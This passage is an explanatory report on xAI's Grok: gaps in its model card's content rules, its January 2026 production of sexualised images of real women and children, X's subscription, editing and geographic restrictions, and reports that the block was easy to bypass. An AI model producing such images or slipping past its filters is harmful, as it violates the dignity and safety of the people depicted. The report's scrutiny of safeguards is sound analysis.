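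None of the twelve kinds covers sexualised pictures of real adults made without their consent. xAI also gives a ban on adult content as an example of a restriction users could add, which suggests that the default rules allowed such content. The card covers only one language model and includes no image tests, so xAI may have had other rules for its image tools. OpenAI had named altering photographs of real people as a new risk when it launched its own image generator in March 2025.

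In January 2026 xAI faced a worldwide backlash because Grok was producing sexualised pictures of women and children. xAI had listed a filter against child abuse material in the September card. Either the filter did not cover the image tools, it missed these pictures, or the pictures fell outside its definition of such material.

xAI first limited image generation and editing in the week before 14 January, as Bloomberg Government's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported. On the 14th, X, the social network where Grok has an account, announced further limits. DW described three measures:

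- Only paying subscribers could create or edit images, to stop anonymous users from abusing the tool.
- "Technological measures" would prevent the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis. This applied to subscribers too.
- X would block users from generating such pictures of real people in places where they are illegal.

The subscription rule and the geographical block are product restrictions, because the same model can serve subscribers and free users, or people in different countries. X did not explain the editing block. The speed of the change suggests a filter or an instruction, but a short round of extra training is possible.

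X's statement covered the Grok account and Grok inside X, so people using the model through another app or an API may not have faced the same limits. The block also seems to have been unreliable at first. The Washington Times (2026) noted multiple reports on 15 January that users could still undress people in pictures with Grok, and TechSpot (2026) mentioned reports that the restriction was easy to bypass. Neither gave a failure rate, so the filter may have been weak or X may not have finished switching it on.
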